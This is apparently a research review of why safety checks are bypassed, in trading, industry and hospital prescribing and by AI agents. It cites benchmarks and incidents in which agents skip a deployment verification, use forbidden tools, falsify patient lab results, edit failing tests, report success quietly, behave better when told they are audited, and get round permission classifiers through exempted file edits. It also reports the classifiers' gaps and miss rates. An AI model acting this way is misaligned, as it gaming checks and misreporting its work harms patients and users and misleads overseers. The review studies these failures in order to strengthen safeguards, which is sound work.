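Sampling makes more sense when people can undo a mistake and the agent keeps repeating it, because finding it once is enough to stop it. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices a day and a fault makes it mislabel every one. Correcting a label costs $5 and checking an invoice costs one cent. If the check catches every wrong label, checking every invoice reveals the fault on the first. Checking one in ten reveals it on the tenth, on average, with about a 1% chance of still missing it after 44 invoices. The nine extra corrections cost $45, but sampling saves $9 a day, so it is cheaper unless a new fault of this kind appears more than once every five days.

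A coding agent's session usually includes both reversible and irreversible actions. The agent edits files that the developer can restore, but it may also send messages or delete live data, which can't be undone. A single sampling rate for the whole session will therefore either waste checks on the edits or leave most of the irreversible actions unchecked.

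## Agents that skip checks to finish a task

An AI agent can also weaken a check on its own during a task. In one example adapted from Anthropic's internal log of misbehavior by its agents, an agent was deploying software when the deployment command failed a preliminary check. The agent ran the command again with an option that skipped verification, apparently without asking anyone.

Anthropic does not report whether the deployment caused harm or whether the agent's instructions stressed speed. It attributes other incidents in the log to "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve of. If that also explains the skipped check, the agent's drive to complete the task was enough to cause it, even without a deadline. Researchers have tested this idea by giving agents tasks that are hard or impossible to finish within the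 rules and varying the pressure.

### A permitted tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on tasks involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or "self-proliferation", such as an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. Each model had two tools that could supposedly do the task. The instructions forbade one of them and explained the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returned an error, so an agent that followed the rules could never finish and should eventually have given up.

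Agents that had not yet broken the rule received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. In each run, the messages had one theme: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's survival, offers of more power, or weak oversight. Any call to the forbidden tool counted as a violation, so nobody had to interpret the agent's behaviour. On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end.

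This comparison probably overstates the effect of pressure, because the final figure counts a violation at any point in the run. A model with the same small chance of breaking the rule at each of the 13 stages (one without pressure and 12 with it) would also have a much higher total by the end. The last column below shows what that total would be if pressure made no difference:

| Model | Before pressure | By the end | Expected by the end if the chance stayed constant |
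|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |

The constant-chance figures are upper limits, since they assume that every scenario is equally tempting. Gemini 2.0 Flash far exceeded its limit, so something during the run made it more likely to break the rule. That could have been the pressure or the repeated failure of the permitted tool. For the other three models, the totals alone don't show that pressure had any effect. The timing is better evidence, at least for GPT-4o, because more than 90% of its violations came immediately after a pressure message. A comparison with neutral messages would show whether the pressure mattered or whether any new message would have done the same.

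When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models almost always answered no. But giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average violation rate from 46.9% to 64.2%, even though the instructions still forbade using it and described the same harm.

### Targets that conflict with the rules

ODCV-Bench, introduced by Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, puts agents under pressure to meet a performance target. In its 40 scenarios, an agent works with files and scripts on a simulated company computer. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but a screening script finds only 30. One model left the script running but changed the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients so that they passed,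 which meant the check no longer protected them.

Each scenario has two versions. The "mandated" version orders the agent to achieve the result, while the "incentivized" version only mentions the target and what depends on it. Four AI models read the record of each run and scored it from 0 to 5. A median of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation. At least three of the four judges agreed on whether it was an intentional violation in 96.5% of runs, though no person checked their verdicts.

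Across both versions, violation rates for the 12 models ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. In the paired runs, the overall rate was 34% for the mandated version and 29% for the incentivized one, so a direct order made only a modest difference. Some models broke the rules more often without the order, including GPT-5.5, which did so in 25% of incentivized runs and 17.5% of mandated ones. Both versions include a target, so the comparison can't show how often the agents would have broken the rules without one.

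*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with a better control. Eight models made economic decisions over 30 periods. In one group the target stayed fixed, and in the other it rose every ten periods. Software compared each action with a numerical limit, such as the largest permitted holding of a risky investment.

No model broke the investment limit with a fixed target, or in the first ten periods with a rising one. Once the rising target exceeded what any permitted trade could achieve, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. In a similar test on wages, the final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320, and five of the eight models paid an illegal wage. These rates include only the actions that agents took, so an agent that refused to trade would not have lowered them.

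This is strong evidence that an unreachable target can cause violations, because the two groups otherwise had the same task. It also suggests that a company watching for a gradual increase in violations might get no warning. In separate one-off tests, all eight models refused when a user asked them to exceed the investment limit, yet two exceeded it in more than 90% of cases when given only a return target. Training a model to refuse bad requests may therefore do little to prevent violations that no user requested.

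### Tests that no correct program can pass

Coding agents face a similar conflict when a test is wrong. To measure how they respond, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in two collections of programming tasks to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. An agent could pass only by altering the tests or writing code that violated the specification, so every pass counted as cheating.

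GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks drawn from real software projects when one expected answer was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some of the measured cheating may have been reasonable repair work. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the software-project tasks but excluded 54 of 348 in one version and 66 of 348 in the other because the altered test files were broken.

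Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar test on newer models, with 20 small tasks and a plan registered in advance. They also varied the pressure. Some agents received no extra message, some were told that they had failed repeatedly, and some were threatened with shutdown. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

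Pressure mattered much less than the choice of model. The three models that cheated did so in 68% of runs with no added pressure, 86% after criticism for repeated failure and 67% under threat of shutdown. The overall effect of pressure was no longer statistically significant once Ozer and Nti corrected for testing several hypotheses. The increase after repeated failure may be real, but they found it in an unplanned analysis.

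Most of this cheating was also quiet. Only 27% of the reports from cheating runs clearly explained the conflict to the user. GPT-5.6, for example, would change its program to satisfy the faulty test and then correctly report that all five tests had passed, which gave the user no reason to look further.

### Rewards in training and instructions in the task

One possible cause is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on passing the tests, a shortcut scores as high as an honest solution and higher than an honest report of failure. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers this explanation, as a conjecture, for models that reach correct answers to science questions by guessing and checking.

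The instructions are the other possible cause. Ozer and Nti told their agents that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, and an agent might reasonably take that as the main goal. To separate the two causes, researchers need to vary the instructions with the same model, and vary the training reward with the same instructions.

A small change to an agent's instructions can greatly reduce cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of puzzles under a loosely worded prompt, but on 1% when it was instructed to stop and explain any faulty test. Ozer and Nti added a short instruction that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models they tried it on cheated in any of 280 runs.

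Raising the stakes has less consistent effects. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), researchers promised agents rewards, threatened them with punishment or told them they would be replaced if they lost a game. These messages affected cheating less than the researchers expected. Explicitly forbidding cheating did not eliminate it. But Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, found a clearer effect in tasks where the rules blocked the user's goal. Under high pressure, the share of rules that Gemini 2.5 Pro followed fell from 69% to 47%. When they shielded the agent's planner from urgent messages and failed attempts, the share fell only to 56%.

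These results suggest that having an acceptable way to fail matters more than how urgent a task sounds. When another *ImpossibleBench* test let agents stop and ask a person for help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and GPT-5.6 usually did, although both received the same instructions, so the difference must come from how the companies built or trained the models. The reward for passing tests could be the cause, but the companies' methods also differ in many other ways. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that the rate of invented references rose from 4.78% before the later stages of training to 56.66% after them, but here too, only an experiment that changes the reward could show whether the reward was the cause.

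Researchers have done such experiments on a smaller scale. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, cite studies in which rewarding models for simple forms of gaming led them to tamper with the reward itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models trained with an instruction that hinted at a loophole learned to use it almost every time. When the researchers removed the hint after training, the cheating almost disappeared. Training can therefore teach a model a shortcut that it uses only when the instructions hint at it, which would explain why there is evidence for both causes.

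### Whether the experiments exaggerate

PropensityBench and ImpossibleBench leave the agent no legitimate way to succeed, which is unusual in real work, and their results do not estimate how often agents misbehave in use. Li and colleagues give the same warning about ODCV-Bench. Phan and colleagues add that an obviously impossible test can leave an agent unsure what the user wants and lead it to try to repair the task.

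Their own benchmark is designed to avoid this problem. The tasks appear possible, the context makes clear that the agent should do its own work, and a forbidden shortcut is available, such as another candidate's answer. Nine recent agents still cheated, at rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, averaged over ten kinds of work, so confusion about impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. However, falsifying a screening result is closer to the skipped deployment check than copying an answer is. The rates also varied widely by task. GPT-6 Sol cheated on every creative-writing task and on none of the software-engineering ones.

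Jiang and Tang argue that simulations are more likely to understate the danger, because real money and legal liability would add pressure. This is possible, but real work can also reduce the pressure, for instance when the agent can ask a colleague. An incident outside a simulation is better evidence of the danger. Ozer and Nti describe an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026 in which agents looking for ways to improve their scores broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards, so the incident shows that such behaviour can have real victims, but not that it is common in everyday use.

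Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work at Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that this may be unavoidable when a test involves high-stakes work that companies don't yet give to models. Recognising the test could distort the results in either direction. A model might follow the rules more carefully because it expects someone to examine its work, or less carefully because nothing real is at stake.

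Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated no less often in runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty. This is only partly reassuring, since an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. Ozer and Nti's experiment suggests that some measured cheating rates may be too low. When they told agents that a human auditor would review every file change, the cheating rate fell from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3, a model they added later. DeepSeek and Qwen hardly changed. If GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 respond to a test they recognise as they did to the announced audit, they will cheat less in that test than in unsupervised work.

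## How often checks are removed, and why

Nobody has measured how often people remove safety checks across industries. Researchers have found rates of 0.45% of software changes, 27% of factory machines and 64% of surveyed developers, but these figures count different things and can't be combined into one rate. Speed or output was a documented motive for several widespread practices, including naked access to stock markets, defeated machine guards and skipped permission prompts. That motive is much less well documented in the famous accidents, where investigators usually found another cause or gave no motive.

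### The rates side by side

The table lists figures from logs first, because logs record what people did. Estimates record what someone believes they did.

| What was counted | Rate | Out of | Method | Year | Was speed shown to be the motive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software changes whose tests a developer explicitly skipped | 0.45% | Changes in 392 open-source projects (average per project) | Log | 2018 | Partly: 36% of answers in a small survey mentioned saving time |
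| Successful builds containing a failure the team had chosen to ignore | 12% | Passing builds in 1,276 open-source projects | Log | 2018 | Not studied |
| Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions | Log | 2026 | Not by the log, but developers in separate interviews named speed |
| Developers who often approved some agent actions without close review | 64% | 203 developers | Survey | 2026 | No |
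| Protective devices out of action | 37% | Devices on machines in German metalworking firms | Expert estimate | 2006 | Partly: 43% of the reasons given concerned time or output |
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 27.2% | Machines in many German industries | Expert estimate | 2020–2022 | Not asked |
| Trading through naked access | 38% | Daily volume in the US stock market | Industry estimate | 2009 | Yes for the market as a whole, alongside cost and secrecy |
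| AI models using a forbidden tool | 46.9% | Test scenarios, average of 12 models | Experiment | 2025 | No: the test did not separate pressure from repeated failure |
| AI agents breaking an investment limit | 87.5% | Actions taken once the target was out of reach | Experiment | 2026 | An impossible target was the cause, not a shortage of time |

An average of these rates would be meaningless, because the same behaviour can produce very different percentages depending on what a researcher counts. Suppose nine developers each run one agent session a day with the prompts on, and a tenth runs three in bypass mode. A quarter of the sessions are in bypass mode, but only a tenth of the developers use it. Removals also differ in their consequences, yet an untested spelling correction and an open guard on a running press would each count as one.

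The methods also have different weaknesses. Logs miss anything the software doesn't record, such as a Git hook someone skipped on their own computer. Safety experts may remember bad workshops better than ordinary ones. Researchers designed the agent experiments to make unsafe behaviour more likely, not to estimate how often it occurs in everyday use.

The table suggests that people tolerate checks more readily when they can keep working while the checks run. A developer can start something else during CI, but a permission prompt stops the agent and a guard can block the operator's view. This is only a plausible pattern, because software projects and factories differ in many other ways.

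### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Researchers have studied ignored warnings much more thoroughly in hospital prescribing. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against information such as the patient's other medicines, allergies and kidney function, and shows an alert if it finds a possible danger. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. The software logs both the alert and the response, so researchers can count overrides and then check patients' records to judge whether each one was reasonable.

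*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) is the latest systematic review of alerts about drugs that may interact harmfully. It included 44 studies and found a combined override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of the same kind of alert, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), combined 16 articles and found a rate of 90%. It also reported the maximum score, 100%, on a standard measure of how much study results differ for reasons other than chance. Even within one field, the average depends heavily on which studies are included.

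The same problem can arise inside a single hospital. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a system with three levels of alert. It stopped the prescription in 96.9% of mandatory alerts, 54.2% of warnings and 1% of reminders. The overall rate works out to 33%, which isn't close to the rate for any of the three levels. If the hospital switched off the reminders, the overall rate would rise to 56% even if no doctor behaved differently.

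Many alerts are false alarms, so a high override rate does not show that doctors are careless. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The share varied widely by alert type. In the individual studies the paper lists, at least 83% of overrides were appropriate for allergy alerts, compared with 12% to 87.5% for alerts about kidney function.

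The study *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers examined 496 overrides and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. If that share held for all overrides, prescribers would accept 40 of every 100 alerts, rightly override 41 and wrongly override 19. This estimate is rough because the 496 overrides came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. The mistaken overrides exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure.

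There is less evidence on whether inappropriate overrides harm patients. Only five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at this, though all five found an increase in harm.

It is also unclear how often doctors override alerts to save time. The reasons they enter most often are that they will monitor the patient or that the patient has tolerated the drug before. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that such answers give little information about alert fatigue. A doctor in a hurry could choose "will monitor" without intending to do it. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* mentioned time pressure, but they also complained of alerts that were irrelevant to their role or appeared at the wrong moment.

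### Sorting the cases by cause

The cases in trading, industry and software have four main documented causes:

- Latency was a reason for naked access, and for OpenAI's decision to let a guardrail run alongside the agent by default. Of the two, only naked access clearly bypassed an existing check.
- Throughput was a reason for defeating machine guards, approving permission prompts without reading them and skipping the gas washes at Sterigenics. In all three cases people had other reasons as well, such as a poor view of the work or a mistaken belief that the chamber was safe.
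- False alarms help to explain why OpenStack developers reran failed tests and why Citigroup's traders were used to dismissing pop-ups.
- Elsewhere the control was never there, or was too loose to be useful. Knight's router had no check on what it sent out, CrowdStrike had no staged release for its data files, and Merrill's limits were far above any normal order.

Some cases fit none of these. Bayer's operators disabled a temperature interlock because the heater was too weak to reach the required temperature, and Citigroup switched off checks in a router because another system already performed them. On many factory machines, the operator could not do the job with the guard shut. Ariane is closest to the latency cases, because its engineers left out three checks to limit a computer's workload. The Inquiry Board did not explain the reason for the workload target.

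Several well-known accidents therefore do not support the claim that people removed a check for speed. Knight and CrowdStrike lacked certain controls, but nobody is known to have rejected those controls for being slow. At Goldman, an employee repeatedly lifted a working control, but the SEC's summary does not give his reason. The regulators did not blame haste for the Citigroup trader's override. At Bayer, investigators found pressure to restart production, but they did not find that this pressure was why either interlock was disabled.

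### Drifting toward the boundary

The causes above explain particular decisions. Safety researchers have proposed three theories for why people keep making such decisions until a safeguard that once worked no longer protects anyone.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, imagined people at work moving inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first means economic failure, crossing the second means an unacceptable workload, and crossing the third may mean an accident. Managers push for lower costs and workers try to save effort, and both pressures tend to move people toward the third boundary. Rasmussen compared the small variations in everyday work to the random movement of gas molecules. The two pressures turn these variations into a steady drift, which he called migration toward the boundary.

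Several layers of protection make the drift harder to notice. If a plant has three defences against the same accident, weakening one has no visible effect, but it may be unsafe if other people, perhaps in a different department, have weakened the other two. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Different people had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking, each trying to keep costs down in their own area, and none of them could easily see how the decisions combined.

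The theory fits Citigroup well. Staff there loosened one control during a crisis and left it loose, and traders repeatedly changed another limit without the required approval. The theory also fits the steady growth in the share of Claude Code users who wrote rules to avoid prompts. It is less useful for Knight, where there was never a check that could drift.

However, most respondents to the newer German survey thought that defeating safeguards had become less common. Rasmussen allowed for such a decline by arguing that safety campaigns can counter the pressure to save money, but must continue for as long as that pressure does. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because both a rise and a fall are consistent with it.

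### When damage becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the "normalisation of deviance" from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up shortly after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers at the company that built the booster rockets had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas inside the boosters. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

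Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how Vaughan began her research expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules. She changed her mind after reading NASA's records, which showed that the agency had consistently followed its decision process. The boosters had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, engineers worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to accept the problem as a tolerable risk. In Vaughan's account, pressure to keep flying was important mainly because it changed what engineers and managers regarded as normal, so nobody had to decide to put the schedule ahead of the crew's safety.

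Other researchers often use her term for something slightly different. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues describe people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures, suffer no bad consequences and gradually become less sensitive to the risk. That description fits Bayer's operators well, as it does the British workshops where everyone considered defeated interlocks normal. Those workers were breaking safety rules, whereas NASA's staff believed that following the rules had made the shuttle safe.

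Merrill Lynch may be closer to Vaughan's original case. Its reviewers were satisfied with the trading controls even though mistaken orders repeatedly disrupted the market. The public accounts don't show whether staff had come to see these disruptions as normal, so the resemblance could be superficial.

Vaughan's idea does not fit Sterigenics well. The technicians asked to skip the washes because they believed an empty chamber was safe, not because they had become used to a known danger. The idea doesn't fit Knight's 97 emails either, because the recipients could not have become used to warnings they never read.

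### Trading thoroughness for efficiency

In *The ETTO Principle*, Erik Hollnagel (2013), who studies industrial and patient safety, starts from ordinary work that goes well. He argues that people and organisations constantly divide limited time and effort between preparing a task and doing it. He calls this the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO). Nobody can maximise both efficiency and thoroughness, so people use shortcuts such as "Normally OK, no need to check", or assume that someone else has already checked.

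One example comes from air traffic controllers at Frankfurt. The official wording of one instruction takes about 4.7 seconds to say, and the controllers' shortened version takes 3.0. They make about 700 transmissions in a busy hour. At 4.7 seconds each, these would take 55 minutes of the hour, before counting the pilots' replies, compared with 35 minutes at 3.0 seconds each. The shortcut breaks the rules on wording, but it may be the only way to handle that much traffic.

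Hollnagel goes too far when he concludes that making such a trade-off is "never wrong in itself". In another of his examples, taken from a 1931 accident book, a saw operator pushed boards past the blade with his fingers more than 1,500 times before he lost a thumb. He could have used a push stick, so each time he was taking a bad risk to save a few seconds, even when he wasn't hurt.

The theory explains sensible removals well, such as skipping tests on a change to a help file. It also fits CrowdStrike's trust in its validator, since the company was relying on a check that had already been done. Hollnagel (2023), in *Human factors in control*, cites a "law of stretched systems", under which people use every improvement to work faster or harder, and they would presumably use the time saved by skipping checks the same way. The extra code changes that Anthropic reports for business users of auto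 mode may be an example.

Hollnagel wrote about people and organisations, and his principle is a weaker guide to AI agents. It suggests that agents would take more shortcuts under pressure, but in Ozer and Nti's experiment the choice of model mattered much more than pressure did.

### Explaining any accident after the fact

All three theories are easy to apply once the outcome is known. If a safeguard weakened before an accident, a supporter of Rasmussen can describe it as migration. If staff had seen warnings and carried on, Vaughan's idea seems to fit, and nearly any skipped step can count as a trade-off in Hollnagel's sense. If the same safeguard had held, a supporter of Rasmussen could credit a counter-pressure, and a supporter of Hollnagel could credit thoroughness. Hollnagel recognises the problem of hindsight in judging workers, who he says are expected to be thorough "when with hindsight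 it was wrong to be efficient". Researchers who choose their examples from accident reports should be just as cautious about hindsight.

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, disputes the common assumption that accidents have warning signs people could have recognised in time. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small faults in a complex system sometimes combine in ways nobody can predict. Before the accident, nothing distinguishes those faults from the many others that turn out to be harmless, so their importance is "an artifact of hindsight". Staff who received Knight's emails saw them as routine system messages, although they look like an obvious warning now.

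Downer also describes accidents in which engineers had good reasons for a belief that turned out to be wrong. In 1988 an 18-foot section of the fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines jet in flight. The designers had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels so that any tear would stay within one or two of them, and they had sound engineering reasons to expect this to work. Ariane only partly fits this pattern, because the engineers' belief was well founded for Ariane 4 but nobody had checked it for Ariane 5.

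To test the theories fairly, researchers would have to predict which checks will weaken, then follow all of them, including those that survive. Experiments on AI agents come closest, because researchers can change the pressure while keeping the rest of the task the same. The rising-target experiment by Ling and colleagues supports the general idea that pressure weakens compliance. But the violations began abruptly, whereas Rasmussen and Vaughan describe a slow process, and 30 rounds of a simulation may be a poor guide to what happens in a company over ten years.

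### What the record leaves out

Most of the detailed evidence about removed checks comes from investigations of failures because, as Hollnagel points out, organisations rarely investigate successes. This makes it hard to judge how dangerous a removal was. If half of all chemical plant explosions involved a disabled interlock, that would be alarming if 5% of plants had one disabled at any given time, but would mean very little if half of them did. Neither CSB report contains that comparison.

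A removal that causes no harm may leave no trace. For example, an operator can take a spare actuator out of a switch before an inspector arrives. Counts based on records therefore tend to be too low. Surveys may overestimate how often checks are removed, because researchers usually study practices that people already consider a problem, and people who care about the problem are more likely to answer.

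The recorded cases also include good decisions as well as mistakes. More than half of the software changes for which developers skipped tests involved documentation or other files without code. In several of the hospital studies, reviewers agreed with most of the overrides. Those studies have an advantage over accident reports because the reviewers judged each override against medical guidelines and the patient's records, whether or not the patient came to harm. Someone investigating an explosion already knows that the decision ended badly, and may find it hard to see how reasonable it seemed at the time.

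The least reliable evidence is about motive. A regulator can establish that a firm broke a rule without finding out why, and a firm that settles has little reason to volunteer that its staff were rushing. Rushing could therefore have played a larger part at Knight or Citigroup than the documents show. Surveys could instead overstate time pressure, since safety specialists explaining other people's behaviour may blame it because they expect it to be the cause. The interviews with developers who use coding agents partly avoid both problems, because the people who skipped the checks gave their own reasons and faced no penalty for doing so, but there were only 18 of them.

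## What would keep agent safeguards in place

Seven measures could help keep an agent's safeguards in place. Researchers have tested some of them on agents, while the case for others comes mainly from trading, factories and software delivery. Nearly all the tests measured how well a check works, not whether people leave it switched on. That they will is mostly an assumption, though a reasonable one if the check is fast and seldom wrong.

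| Measure | Tested on agents? | Support from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Make the check cheap | Yes | Faster hardware for brokers' risk checks |
| Reduce false alarms and let work continue | Yes | Overridden hospital alerts |
| Enforce the check from outside | Yes, mainly on a benchmark | Brokers' exclusive control of their checks |
| Apply it to everyone | No | The ban on naked access |
| Make bypasses narrow, logged and temporary | Partly | Managed bypasses in chemical plants |
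| Fail closed for irreversible actions | Partly | Machine interlocks |
| Measure coverage and catch rate | The methods, but not their effect on erosion | Facebook's test selection |

### Making the check cheap

Claude Code's auto mode saves time by exempting most actions from its classifier. Reading and searching files changes nothing, so those actions run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately because, as Anthropic explains, developers can review them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

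The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it objects, the same model reads the same material again and reasons about it before giving a final verdict. Anthropic measured the errors with and without the second stage:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
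| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Misses rise because the second stage can overturn a block but cannot add one. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

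If 200 actions in a session reached the classifier, the fast filter alone would wrongly block about 17 of them, and the two stages together about one. The fast filter alone catches 93.4% of overeager actions, compared with 83% for the full system. But it would catch fewer overall if its extra false alarms led more than about one user in nine to switch the check off. That seems plausible, given that a quarter of Claude Code sessions were starting in bypass mode before auto mode became the default.

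The exemption for file edits also lets unauthorised changes through. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling "stale" jobs without saying exactly which. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 93 of them (36.8%) were file edits that never reached the classifier. Of those edits, 51 affected things the user had not authorised. For instance, when the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored objects, it edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect.

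Auto mode missed 81% of all the unauthorised actions and 70% of those the classifier examined. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. But the exemption is a more general problem, because exempting a type of tool is safe only if that tool cannot do serious damage. A team could keep the exemption for ordinary source code and send edits to live configuration files through the classifier, which would add a little delay.

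Checks can also come to need less time or computing power as the technology improves, as they did when brokers moved risk checks into hardware. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version increased computation by 23.7%, and the 2026 version increases it by about 1%. Most of the reduction comes from a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the model already produces while it writes an answer. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

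*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation, a reduction of about 29-fold. The paper's 40-fold figure compares it with an intermediate design that used more compute than the previous generation. Hired attackers also found fewer serious weaknesses in the new system, about 0.005 per thousand attempts, against 0.019 for the older one. The reduction in false alarms is less certain. Anthropic reports that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but in the paper's own comparison the older system refused only 0.073% of traffic.

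The figures for these classifiers cover the computing cost of screening text. They don't cover latency or the screening of an agent's commands. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that cost from Anthropic's prices and the amount of text each classifier handled. The same technique might still suit agents. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog estimates that a separate filter model adds about 25% to running costs, while a method that reuses the main model's computation adds only one extra layer of computation. This method needs access to the model's internal activity, so companies that rent a model through an online service would depend on the provider to build it.

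### Reducing false alarms without stopping the work

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. A false alarm then usually results in one retry, whereas a permission prompt can leave an unattended agent waiting all night.

Codex has a similar reviewer. In the sample of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer examined the 720 that needed to leave the sandbox and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At that rate, if each session had 200 actions, about one session in 17 would stop for a person. By April 2026, the mode with this reviewer accounted for most of the text that OpenAI's staff processed with the desktop version of Codex. That is the closest thing to evidence that people will keep such a check switched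 on, though the figure gives more weight to long tasks and OpenAI's staff are not typical users.

Retries also give a mistaken agent more chances to get a dangerous action approved. If a check misses 17% of dangerous actions, an agent that makes three independent attempts has about a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and the agent often tries something safer instead. Claude Code still hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and OpenAI says Codex stops after three in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews.

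Clearer instructions can reduce false alarms and misses at the same time. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on Ji and colleagues' vague requests. They recorded what each agent tried to do, then submitted the same actions again with a sentence added to the user's request, such as one that let the agent delete only files in the development area that belonged to Alex and to one project.

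| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The high miss rates for the original requests make the checkers look worse than they are. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No checker could have determined, for instance, that the user wanted to delete only their own files. When the researchers reran all the tasks with the rules stated, the agents attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

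This protection takes little effort, but someone has to write the rule down. Yang and colleagues took their statements from the benchmark's answer key, so each one was complete and correct. A hurried user might leave out the one restriction that matters. Even stated rules are not always enough. In one test, the Codex reviewer identified 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, usually with a note that the damage would be small or reversible.

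A checker can also avoid false alarms by looking at what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records the effects. A language model compares the effects with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay; otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

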